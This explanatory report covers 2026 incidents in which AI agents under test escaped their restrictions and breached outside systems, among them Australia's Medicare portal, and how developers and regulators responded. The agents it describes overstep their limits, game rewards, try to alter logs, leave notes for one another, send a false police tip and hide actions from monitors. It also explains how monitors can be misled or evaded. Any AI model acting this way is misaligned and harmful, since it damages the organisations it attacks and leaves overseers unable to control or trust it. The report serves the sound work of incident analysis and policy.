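Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-defence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. The institute was among the last to hear, although it was probably the body best placed to see at once why the email mattered.

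OpenAI had offered in its email to brief Services Australia's security staff, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

OpenAI could have told the government about a week before the email, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had a written record of the incident by then, so either the news had not reached Altman or he chose not to pass it on.

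### Ministers, police and parliament

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. This was 14 days after the email and 98 days after the intrusion. He had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". The documents in Information Age show that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

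Albanese complained about the delay and the choice of inbox. But he also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review of its arrangements for such incidents, and asked whether anyone had committed a crime.

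On 6 October Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon began with an apology and conceded that the breach should not have happened, that OpenAI's response was "not good enough", and that the company should have contacted ministers directly. He said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. OpenAI was extending its search of old tests back to November 2025, and Kwon said it would support a legal duty to report such breaches.

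As evidence that the company had changed, he said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounded if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. This had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours the week before, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Two days is a great improvement on 84, but the example also shows that OpenAI's agents were still getting into Australian government systems more than two months after the company learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

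Nobody is likely to face charges over the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This reason is odd, because the prime minister had announced the breach to the world's press and his government had promised to consider a referral to the police. HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no current law, but without an investigation or a court ruling that remains an opinion. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but it is less clear whether a company commits the offence when none of its staff intended or knew of the intrusion.

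### What Australia has decided

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from its rapid review and accepted all of them. It also announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could punish companies for breaking security rules, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027.

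The recommendation on reporting asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), though some headlines made this sound more settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text creates no new duty and sets no start date. Albanese went further, saying that national AI standards due by the end of the year would require companies to notify the government properly, but he did not say how quickly.

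A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI did not know anything had happened for the first 54 of the 84 days between the breach and the email. If the law had required a report within, say, three days of discovery, Services Australia would have heard in mid-August, almost two months after the intrusion. To shorten the first 54 days, companies would have to watch their agents during tests, or at least check the records soon afterwards. A reporting deadline alone could discourage this monitoring, because companies would have to report only the breaches they discovered.

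The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that an employee wanted the harm. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

It is unclear whether the offence would have covered the Medicare breach. A prosecutor could point out that some OpenAI staff had noticed other agents breaking their limits in late May, three weeks earlier. OpenAI could answer that those agents had reached the internet without permission, whereas the Medicare agent was supposed to look things up online. A court would also have to decide whether reading program files and aggregate statistics counts as harm. Albanese called the breach's direct implications minor.

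Threatening companies with prosecution could discourage them from looking for breaches and reporting them. Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its records and reported what it found. The government seems aware of this risk, since companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics.

The government has not published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The public still has no official explanation of why Services Australia missed the intrusion. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Services Australia and the Signals Directorate both helped to review a failure in which they had an interest. A summary of what the monitoring missed would probably help other agencies more than attackers, though there may be good reasons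 not to publish details of a government network's defences.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, said the plan did not explain where the government would find people able to test these models and investigate incidents.

### What other developers found in old records

The search that uncovered the Medicare breach was part of a wider effort. Anthropic also searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It later found that one of its agents had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Meta and Google also reported incidents.

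An agent can send the police a false tip like this one without breaking into anything, so a reviewer who looks only for signs of hacking could easily miss it. The police also have no obvious reason to suspect an AI agent, and may spend hours on the tip before they find that it is untrue.

At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no Australian case like OpenAI's. This offers some reassurance, but no team of people can read that many transcripts, so the result depends heavily on what the company's software was set to detect. Outsiders cannot repeat the search because only Anthropic has the records.

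OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Probing can mean only testing a site for weaknesses, so the disclosure alone does not show that the agents got in. Reports that also mention Medicare can blur this distinction, because in that case an agent did enter the server and read its files.

Developers also share some testers, such as Irregular, a security company that builds and runs hacking evaluations for several of them. Sharing a contractor can spread a mistake, because a test environment that wrongly allows internet access at one developer may do the same at another. It can also help to uncover mistakes. Each developer can search only its own records, but a contractor that learns of a fault in one client's test can immediately check its other clients' tests if its contracts allow it. Responsibility becomes harder to assign, however,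 because the contractor may control the test environment while the developer controls the model, and an organisation that finds an intruder may not know about either arrangement.

### UK AISI and its 122 test runs

UK AISI, a government body, had the same problem in July 2026, when its agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, including the attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The institute was no better than the companies at keeping its agents within their limits, but it published its findings within days, much sooner than the companies did.

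UK AISI had an easier job than OpenAI. A small team can read 122 records closely, whereas OpenAI was searching billions of runs from earlier months. UK AISI was also looking for this sort of behaviour, because its tests are meant to find out what models will do, and it had no product on sale whose reputation might suffer. These differences don't excuse OpenAI's 30 days of silence after it found the breach, because the search was over by then.

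The 10 runs make up about 8% of the total. That is a rough estimate of how often AI agents misbehave under the test's relaxed safeguards, and it may not hold under other conditions. With so few runs, a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 4% to about 14%, assuming the runs were independent of one another.

The rate could be higher or lower for ordinary products. Most people ask for routine things and use models with their safeguards on, which should make incidents rarer. But customers also give agents access to real email and bank accounts, and products run so often that even a very low rate could produce many incidents.

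The missing rate cannot be calculated from the companies' figures. OpenAI has alerted more than 100 organisations and searched billions of runs, but dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless. About 700 agents took part in the attack on a single organisation, Hugging Face, while the agent that entered the Medicare portal also tried at least one other agency. In many of the runs, the agent may have had no chance to reach an outside system. The count also includes only the incidents that OpenAI's search found.

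### How long each case took

In the cases below, the organisation running the agent found the incident through its own records or monitoring, so it knew whose agent was responsible as soon as it knew what had happened. At Hugging Face, by contrast, attribution took a week.

| Case | First harmful act | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 54 days | 30 days to Services Australia; 39 days to the prime minister's office |
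| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | About the end of September | Unclear | Within 48 hours, by OpenAI's account |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Up to about four months | Unclear; public disclosure on 30 July |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | Unclear | Unclear; public disclosure in September |
| Evaluation runs (UK AISI) | July | Days at most | Published within days |

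The Medicare row measures notification time from 11 August, when OpenAI found the breach. The news took 39 days to reach the prime minister's office, including nine days after it first reached the Australian government.

### Do outsiders usually find these events first?

In the cases in the table, OpenAI found the Medicare breach, Anthropic found its own three, and UK AISI found the actions of its own agents. These cases do not support the idea, which seemed natural after the attack on Hugging Face, that victims and outside researchers discover such events before the developers do. The maintainer of the software project saw and rejected the malicious code, but may not have known that an AI agent wrote it.

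Even the attack on Hugging Face only partly fits the claim, because OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks before Hugging Face noticed the break-in.

However, a simple count favours the developers too much. A search of old records can only find what the owner of the records can see, so cases found this way are always discovered by an insider. An organisation that noticed a strange intrusion in May, blamed a criminal and changed its passwords would not appear in a count of AI incidents, and neither would incidents that nobody has noticed.

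OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old records after Hugging Face detected that it had been attacked. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder, as Services Australia did, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed in OpenAI's records for much longer.

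## Stopping training and withholding a model: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic searched old records and learned what their agents had already done. Both also stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026 to prevent new incidents. They restarted most of it within weeks, before they could fully explain why the agents had misbehaved.

### What a company can switch off

The most limited way to stop an AI system is to end one agent's task. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes doing this to both its own agents and its customers'. If monitoring software flags an agent in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. If the agent runs through a customer's own software, the task ends. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks. Other agents keep running, even if they have the same fault.

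Stopping a test halts all the agents taking it. The company then can't measure the ability it tests, which may be the one the company is most worried about. The same model can also keep running elsewhere. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, but nine days later its staff were still finding versions of the research model in use.

Stopping a training run costs more. Both companies paused reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers save copies of the model along the way, so a pause doesn't destroy earlier work. Anthropic used such a copy in February, when it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. The main loss is time on expensive computers. The run that produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI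 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pausing a run doesn't take finished copies of the model out of use.

A company can stop its own staff from using a model. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job which work could restart. Such a pause may become harder, because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and switching them off would then weaken its defences.

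The last option is to withdraw a public service, as happened with Fable 5 in June, but this cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong. None of the pauses described below involved withdrawing a public service. GPT-5.6 stayed on sale even though agents running on it had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it.

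### OpenAI's August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced it would slow the development of Astra. Early tests suggested the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

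Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after the pause had ended. Its reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The pause covered "our latest models intended for deployment". Taken literally, this excludes research prototypes, and a research prototype had carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had shut down that model's family separately in July, but readers could not tell whether it was still training other prototypes. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) omitted these limits, although the article said "some aspects of AI training".

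OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run. It wanted to train and test on a smaller scale first, to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the run on 28 August, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 3 September it released Astra. The August posts use "we" throughout and do not name the person or committee that took these decisions.

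OpenAI's best published evidence came from a test with decoys, in which a model given a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement but weak support for restarting the run, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and used a finished version of Astra, while the restarted run would train future versions.

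### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Its task was to identify who wrote a blog post, and it had been having trouble doing so. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company strengthened its security.

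According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, monitoring raised an alert but the run failed to end automatically, which confused staff about whether they should end it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert counted as severe, that was about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed.

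OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) This pause was much wider than the August one. Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own systems to look for other gaps. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

The Associated Press connected the pause to a different event. It reported in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Both events may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI's stated conditions concern only the gap found on 20 September.

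Training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. The company said it had repaired these weaknesses and that none of the routes it found was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitoring, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That claim allows for a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitoring would detect.

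Outside evidence was limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

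### GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, news emerged that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says it held the model back to meet its safety standards. It remains unclear who made the decision and what conditions the model would have to meet before release.

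Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. So the improvement did not reliably carry over to the next version. A developer that withholds a model from release can also keep using it internally, where OpenAI's agents had caused most of the trouble in July.

### Anthropic's two pauses

Anthropic acted after discovering that its models had entered three organisations' systems, and after UK AISI reported on its own tests. Anthropic's models, mostly Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in those tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

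In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed on 31 August 2026 that it had "paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models" and, briefly, its internal ones. The internal tests restarted with software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Before restarting the external tests, Anthropic asked its testers to check before every test that the environment was sealed, make sure that the task could be solved, and monitor the model as it worked. It also asked them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"). In the earlier tests, the models had been told that they had no internet access when they did.

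The second pause covered "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models" and lasted several weeks. An RL environment is a practice task and the software that scores it. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software. Anthropic did not say how many environments it had paused or what share of its training they made up, so a LessWrong commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, could only infer that the pause "seems smaller in magnitude" than OpenAI's.

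In April, the company had frozen all changes to its RL environments for about a month so that staff could repair them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training.

### Restarting without a full explanation

When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in early July, it had done little more than close a known route. It had learned more by late August. In a technical report published two days before the largest run restarted, OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour partly to training, and it had begun to discourage cheating at more stages of training.

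The September incident showed that this explanation was incomplete. According to OpenAI, the agent acted as it did even though the reward system already penalised that behaviour. The published evidence for the October restart covered barriers, monitoring and ways to shut agents down, but not why the penalty had failed, and abandoning the model left that question open.

To test one possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems, while the version from before this training and several public models behaved much better. This is good evidence that flawed environments can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't establish that they caused the real incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* pointed out that external testing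 had resumed before Anthropic finished its investigation. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and called the field "unsettled science".

Restarting without a full explanation can still be reasonable. Researchers need some training runs to find out what goes wrong in training, and a good barrier works whatever the agent's reasons for trying to get past it. But by 20 September an agent had found a gap in the barriers OpenAI built in August, and OpenAI's own attackers then found more gaps. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

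### Do voluntary pauses prove anything?

The pauses show that companies will stop some valuable work without a court order or law forcing them to. OpenAI wrote that its security changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it now uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitors. Its two costliest decisions, to abandon one model during training and to withhold another that it could have sold, are the best evidence of restraint.

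But outsiders depended on the companies for nearly everything they knew about the pauses, and often heard late.

| What stopped | When the public learned of the stop | When work restarted | When the public learned of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of models intended for release | 18 August | After two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | 18 August | 28 August | 1 September |
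| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | About 25 September | 1 October | 23 October |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | 31 August | By 31 August | 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | 31 August | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August |

For three weeks in October, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought that its most advanced training was still paused, though it had resumed. The length of the pause is also uncertain. OpenAI counts 11 days, starting on 20 September, when it stopped the one affected run. The Associated Press account implies that the wider pause began on 25 September, in which case most of the work stopped for only about six days.

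Anthropic's statements were also hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause of several weeks was probably under way at the time. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic considered its pause much narrower than OpenAI's, but nobody outside the company could check this.

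A company's written policy doesn't settle when it must stop, either. OpenAI's policy requires a temporary pause when a model reaches a certain level, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached it. In July, safety experts argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have done so, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

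Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so the promise no longer applies when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

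The summer's pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably paused some training at about the same time, so the pauses did not test whether either company would stop alone for long. Both companies now favour coordinated "pacing", and Anthropic wants outsiders to be able to verify it. President Trump has said that the United States won't be "putting on brakes".

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The training run that failed to stop automatically in September suggests this requirement would be useful. But to settle the dispute over voluntary pauses, an inspector would also need access to the companies' computer records to confirm what they had stopped and when they had restarted it.

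## The American guidance on AI control incidents and the White House task force

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out for themselves when to stop a misbehaving agent and what to check before restarting it. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices to guide these decisions. All ten are voluntary, but some press reports omitted this. The Russian article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), for example, lists compulsory notification of the authorities as one of the practices.

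In July 2025, before the incidents, the White House's AI Action Plan called for AI to become part of "existing incident response doctrine". *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, quotes this passage. More than 400 people took part in the workshop.

The Commerce Department body that tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 led NIST's part of the work. According to ExecutiveGov, it drew on its experience testing frontier models, and members of a NIST industry consortium commented on the practices.

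### Who the practices are for

The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI's tests in July fit this description well. Companies that only use highly capable agents may also follow the practices but are not the main audience. CISA (2026) had already published separate advice for them in May, together with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

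| Stage | Practices | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Restrict each agent to the access its task needs, and assume it will find any weakness; hold drills and agree on how to grade incidents |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protecting the monitors | Watch the model, the software around it, the computer and the network; attack the monitors to test them |
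| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep the model and its records, including actions that a control blocked; stop the agent |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild from clean copies and test every barrier before restarting |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell each of them what happened |

Most of this is ordinary computer security, but some of it is specific to AI. For example, operators should treat anything an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor, because the monitor is often another AI model and a well-chosen sentence might mislead it. Blocked actions are also evidence of what an agent was trying to do, as the failed attempts to alter logs were at OpenAI.

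### Stopping an agent and starting it again

The agencies want operators to write a shutdown policy in advance. According to The Vanguard USA, it should cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. The condition about monitors might require an operator to stop an agent that has done nothing visibly wrong, because nobody can see what it is doing. Software should automatically end the affected agent's task and pause similar agents. Staff should then check whether those agents were involved or had the same weakness.

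OpenAI fell short of this on 27 June, when its staff let ExploitGym continue after an alert, and again on 20 September, when a training run failed to end automatically.

A training run, evaluation or deployment should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, based on a structured assessment that may cover several runs. Staff should also record the decision and any remaining risk. These requirements make an agent harder to restart than to stop, which is sensible because a premature restart can harm other people, while an unnecessary stop mostly wastes computer time.

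Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want executives more personally involved in both pausing and restarting systems. That would be dangerous if staff thought they had to find an executive before stopping anything, because a system can do its damage quickly, as Knight Capital's router did in 45 minutes.

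An executive's approval is also worth little if the executive doesn't know what went wrong. The agencies want leaders to learn of the risks before they decide, but in early July the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents had not heard about the agents' message board.

Before a restart, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism all work. It should also find both the flaw the agent used and the underlying cause of the incident. OpenAI did only part of this before it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

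For incidents during training, the agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", according to National Law Review. The repair should neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it contacting an outside website, the model may learn to stop, or it may learn to do so where the monitor doesn't look. Both results produce fewer alerts, so the developer can't tell them apart by counting.

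### Who watches the agents

The agencies caution developers against relying only on AI to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers now rely on AI almost entirely, because their tests produce more records than people can read.

One developer's figures support Painter's point. It disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a summary of an article by a security company's expert. A person reading those records at random would have to read about 23,500, on average, to find one incident. People can realistically check only the records that software has picked out, so what they find depends largely on how good that software is.

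Fixed rules help because they do not depend on a model's judgement. An agent can't use persuasion to get past a network filter, although one got around OpenAI's filter in September by other means. Operators can also place decoys, known as canaries, outside an agent's permitted area to raise an alarm when the agent touches them. A decoy can expose an escape even if the monitoring model has misjudged the agent's intentions.

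The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood showed the value of specialists by reading the agents' reasoning and disputing OpenAI's account of the agents' goals. An established security firm might be better at tracing stolen credentials through a network. But the limits OpenAI set on the outside investigation would have hindered either kind of auditor.

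### Whom to tell

An operator should notify every organisation whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. In July that would have included the Modal customer whose poorly secured program the agents used. The operator should also give the victims' staff a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the July attack from its own records, while OpenAI held the records from the agents' side.

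The agencies ask operators to meet any legal duties first, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA. According to National Law Review, these voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why. An ordinary report of a break-in would describe the damaged system and could easily leave this out.

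The agencies want operators to tell the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. This wording is loose enough that a company could excuse a late announcement by saying it was still checking the facts, as OpenAI did after its 30-day delay in the Medicare case.

Developers should also have a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. This helps a victim that suspects a particular company, but it would have helped little in July, when OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement and still assumed that the agents belonged to someone else.

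### Hard cases for the definition

A control incident requires "uninstructed" actions, and the agencies treat an agent as instructed when it obeys commands planted by an attacker. Cases that mix instructed and uninstructed actions are harder to classify. For example, a test agent might read a web page on which an attacker has hidden a command to copy a password file. The agent copies the file and then, without further prompting, uses the passwords to enter a hospital's network. The hidden command covered the copying but probably not the break-in. NIST, NSA and CISA write that planted instructions would not be the "primary cause" of a control incident, which allows the break-in to count separately.

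The distinction gives developers an incentive to blame a planted command, because they can then present themselves as victims of a crime instead of having to explain why their controls failed to stop an agent that acted alone. Investigators should therefore ask for the agent's full record before accepting that somebody misled it.

At OpenAI, agents acted on notes that other agents had left, a kind of planted instruction that neither the operator nor an attacker had written. The resulting actions still count as uninstructed under the agencies' definition, which covers incidents involving "one or more" agents. This seems right, because otherwise an incident would no longer count as a control incident if the agents had given one another orders.

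Responders often have to act before they know the cause. According to Lebanon24, an expert from BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, objected that this makes the definition hard to apply. The investigator typically has an account name, a set of permissions and a list of actions, but cannot see why the agent acted. The expert would first ask whose credentials the agent used. This advice suits his company's business, but it is also good advice, since cancelling stolen credentials helps whether the intruder is a criminal or a stray test agent.

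He gave the example of OpenCode, a service that in October exposed some users' keys for AI models. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, and it needed a request from the account holder, who might not know about the leak. In such a case, arguing over whether an AI agent had been "instructed" would only waste time. The definition is more useful afterwards, for deciding what to report and which controls to fix.

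It also depends on what counts as "significant". The agencies suggest that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents, but they have put off defining a common severity scale. Until one exists, two developers could grade the same event differently and both claim to be following the guidance.

### Victims that train no AI

Services Australia did not train or run the agent that entered its website, so the October practices are not mainly intended for it. The May advice is for organisations adopting their own agents, so it isn't intended for Services Australia either. The agency could use NIST's general guide to incident response, but the examples in that guide all begin with a human attacker.

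Parnes criticised the October guidance for leaving victims exposed. He co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but his criticism is largely right, because victims depend on the developer to notify them. In the Medicare case, that notice took 84 days.

In the agencies' defence, they wrote the document for developers and did not present it as complete. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST described it as progress on one recommendation in the Action Plan and said later phases might follow. Starting with developers also makes sense because a handful of companies run most of the riskiest tests, and stopping an agent at its source protects every possible victim, including those that will never read any guidance. But the agencies would have needed only a page or two to tell victims what to look for, which records to keep and which agency to call if they suspect an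 AI agent.

### What the agencies have left for later

Besides the severity scale, the agencies deferred the question of how to safely test the defences of critical systems by having AI agents attack them. For now, they advise doing this only where an agent that exceeds its instructions could not harm a critical system. Developers need an answer now, because OpenAI has already used teams of agents to attack its own research systems.

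In *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin published on 2 November, NIST promises to update the general incident-response guide and to work on how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the updated guide may have two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and the other on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that may cause harm. If the second part also covers harm to outsiders, it could answer much of Parnes's criticism.

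Workshop participants also wanted stronger contracts that specify what each vendor must do and when it must notify the others of an incident, ExecutiveGov reports. A company may buy an agent from a reseller, which gets the model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud provider's computers. Customers could benefit from such terms without waiting for a new law. The terms would not have helped Services Australia or Hugging Face, because neither had bought the agent that broke in.

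There is also no international record of near-misses. Eurasia Review argues for a common format for describing the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained the agent and what effects followed. British officials could then compare an incident in London with one in California. The proposal is modest and inexpensive, but companies would have to trust that their rivals were also reporting honestly.

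The guidance is voluntary but may still have legal effects. A National Law Review article predicts that courts will use the practices as a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance forms. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, can hardly rely on the guidance because it was published three months after the attack on Hugging Face, but a company that ignores it in 2027 will have less excuse.

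### "Super intelligence" and the White House accord

The word "AI" barely appears in the guidance because of Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September. The order directs executive agencies to use "super intelligence" in official communications for the technologies that federal law defines as AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA also renamed its AI security centre.

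Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but under the order the term also covers systems as simple as a spam filter. A hospital administrator could reasonably assume that a document about incidents in "super intelligence training" concerns the distant future, when it concerns events that happened in July. The order did not change the statutes, so lawyers must remember that its term and the one in the statutes have the same legal meaning.

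On the same day, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

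The accord was the government's second voluntary scheme in two months. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed the framework Trump ordered in June for testing new models. The October guidance was the third scheme. Together the three cover testing before release, company management and the response to incidents, but a company can leave any of them without a penalty. The promise of outside auditors may be the most useful part of the accord, since the October guidance also calls for them and gives them something to check. Its value will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether they can publish what they find.

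### The task force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). This task force of presidential advisers has a 120-day deadline, in early 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is its vice chair.

At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies, emergency services and other critical organisations to report AI-powered attacks and security weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

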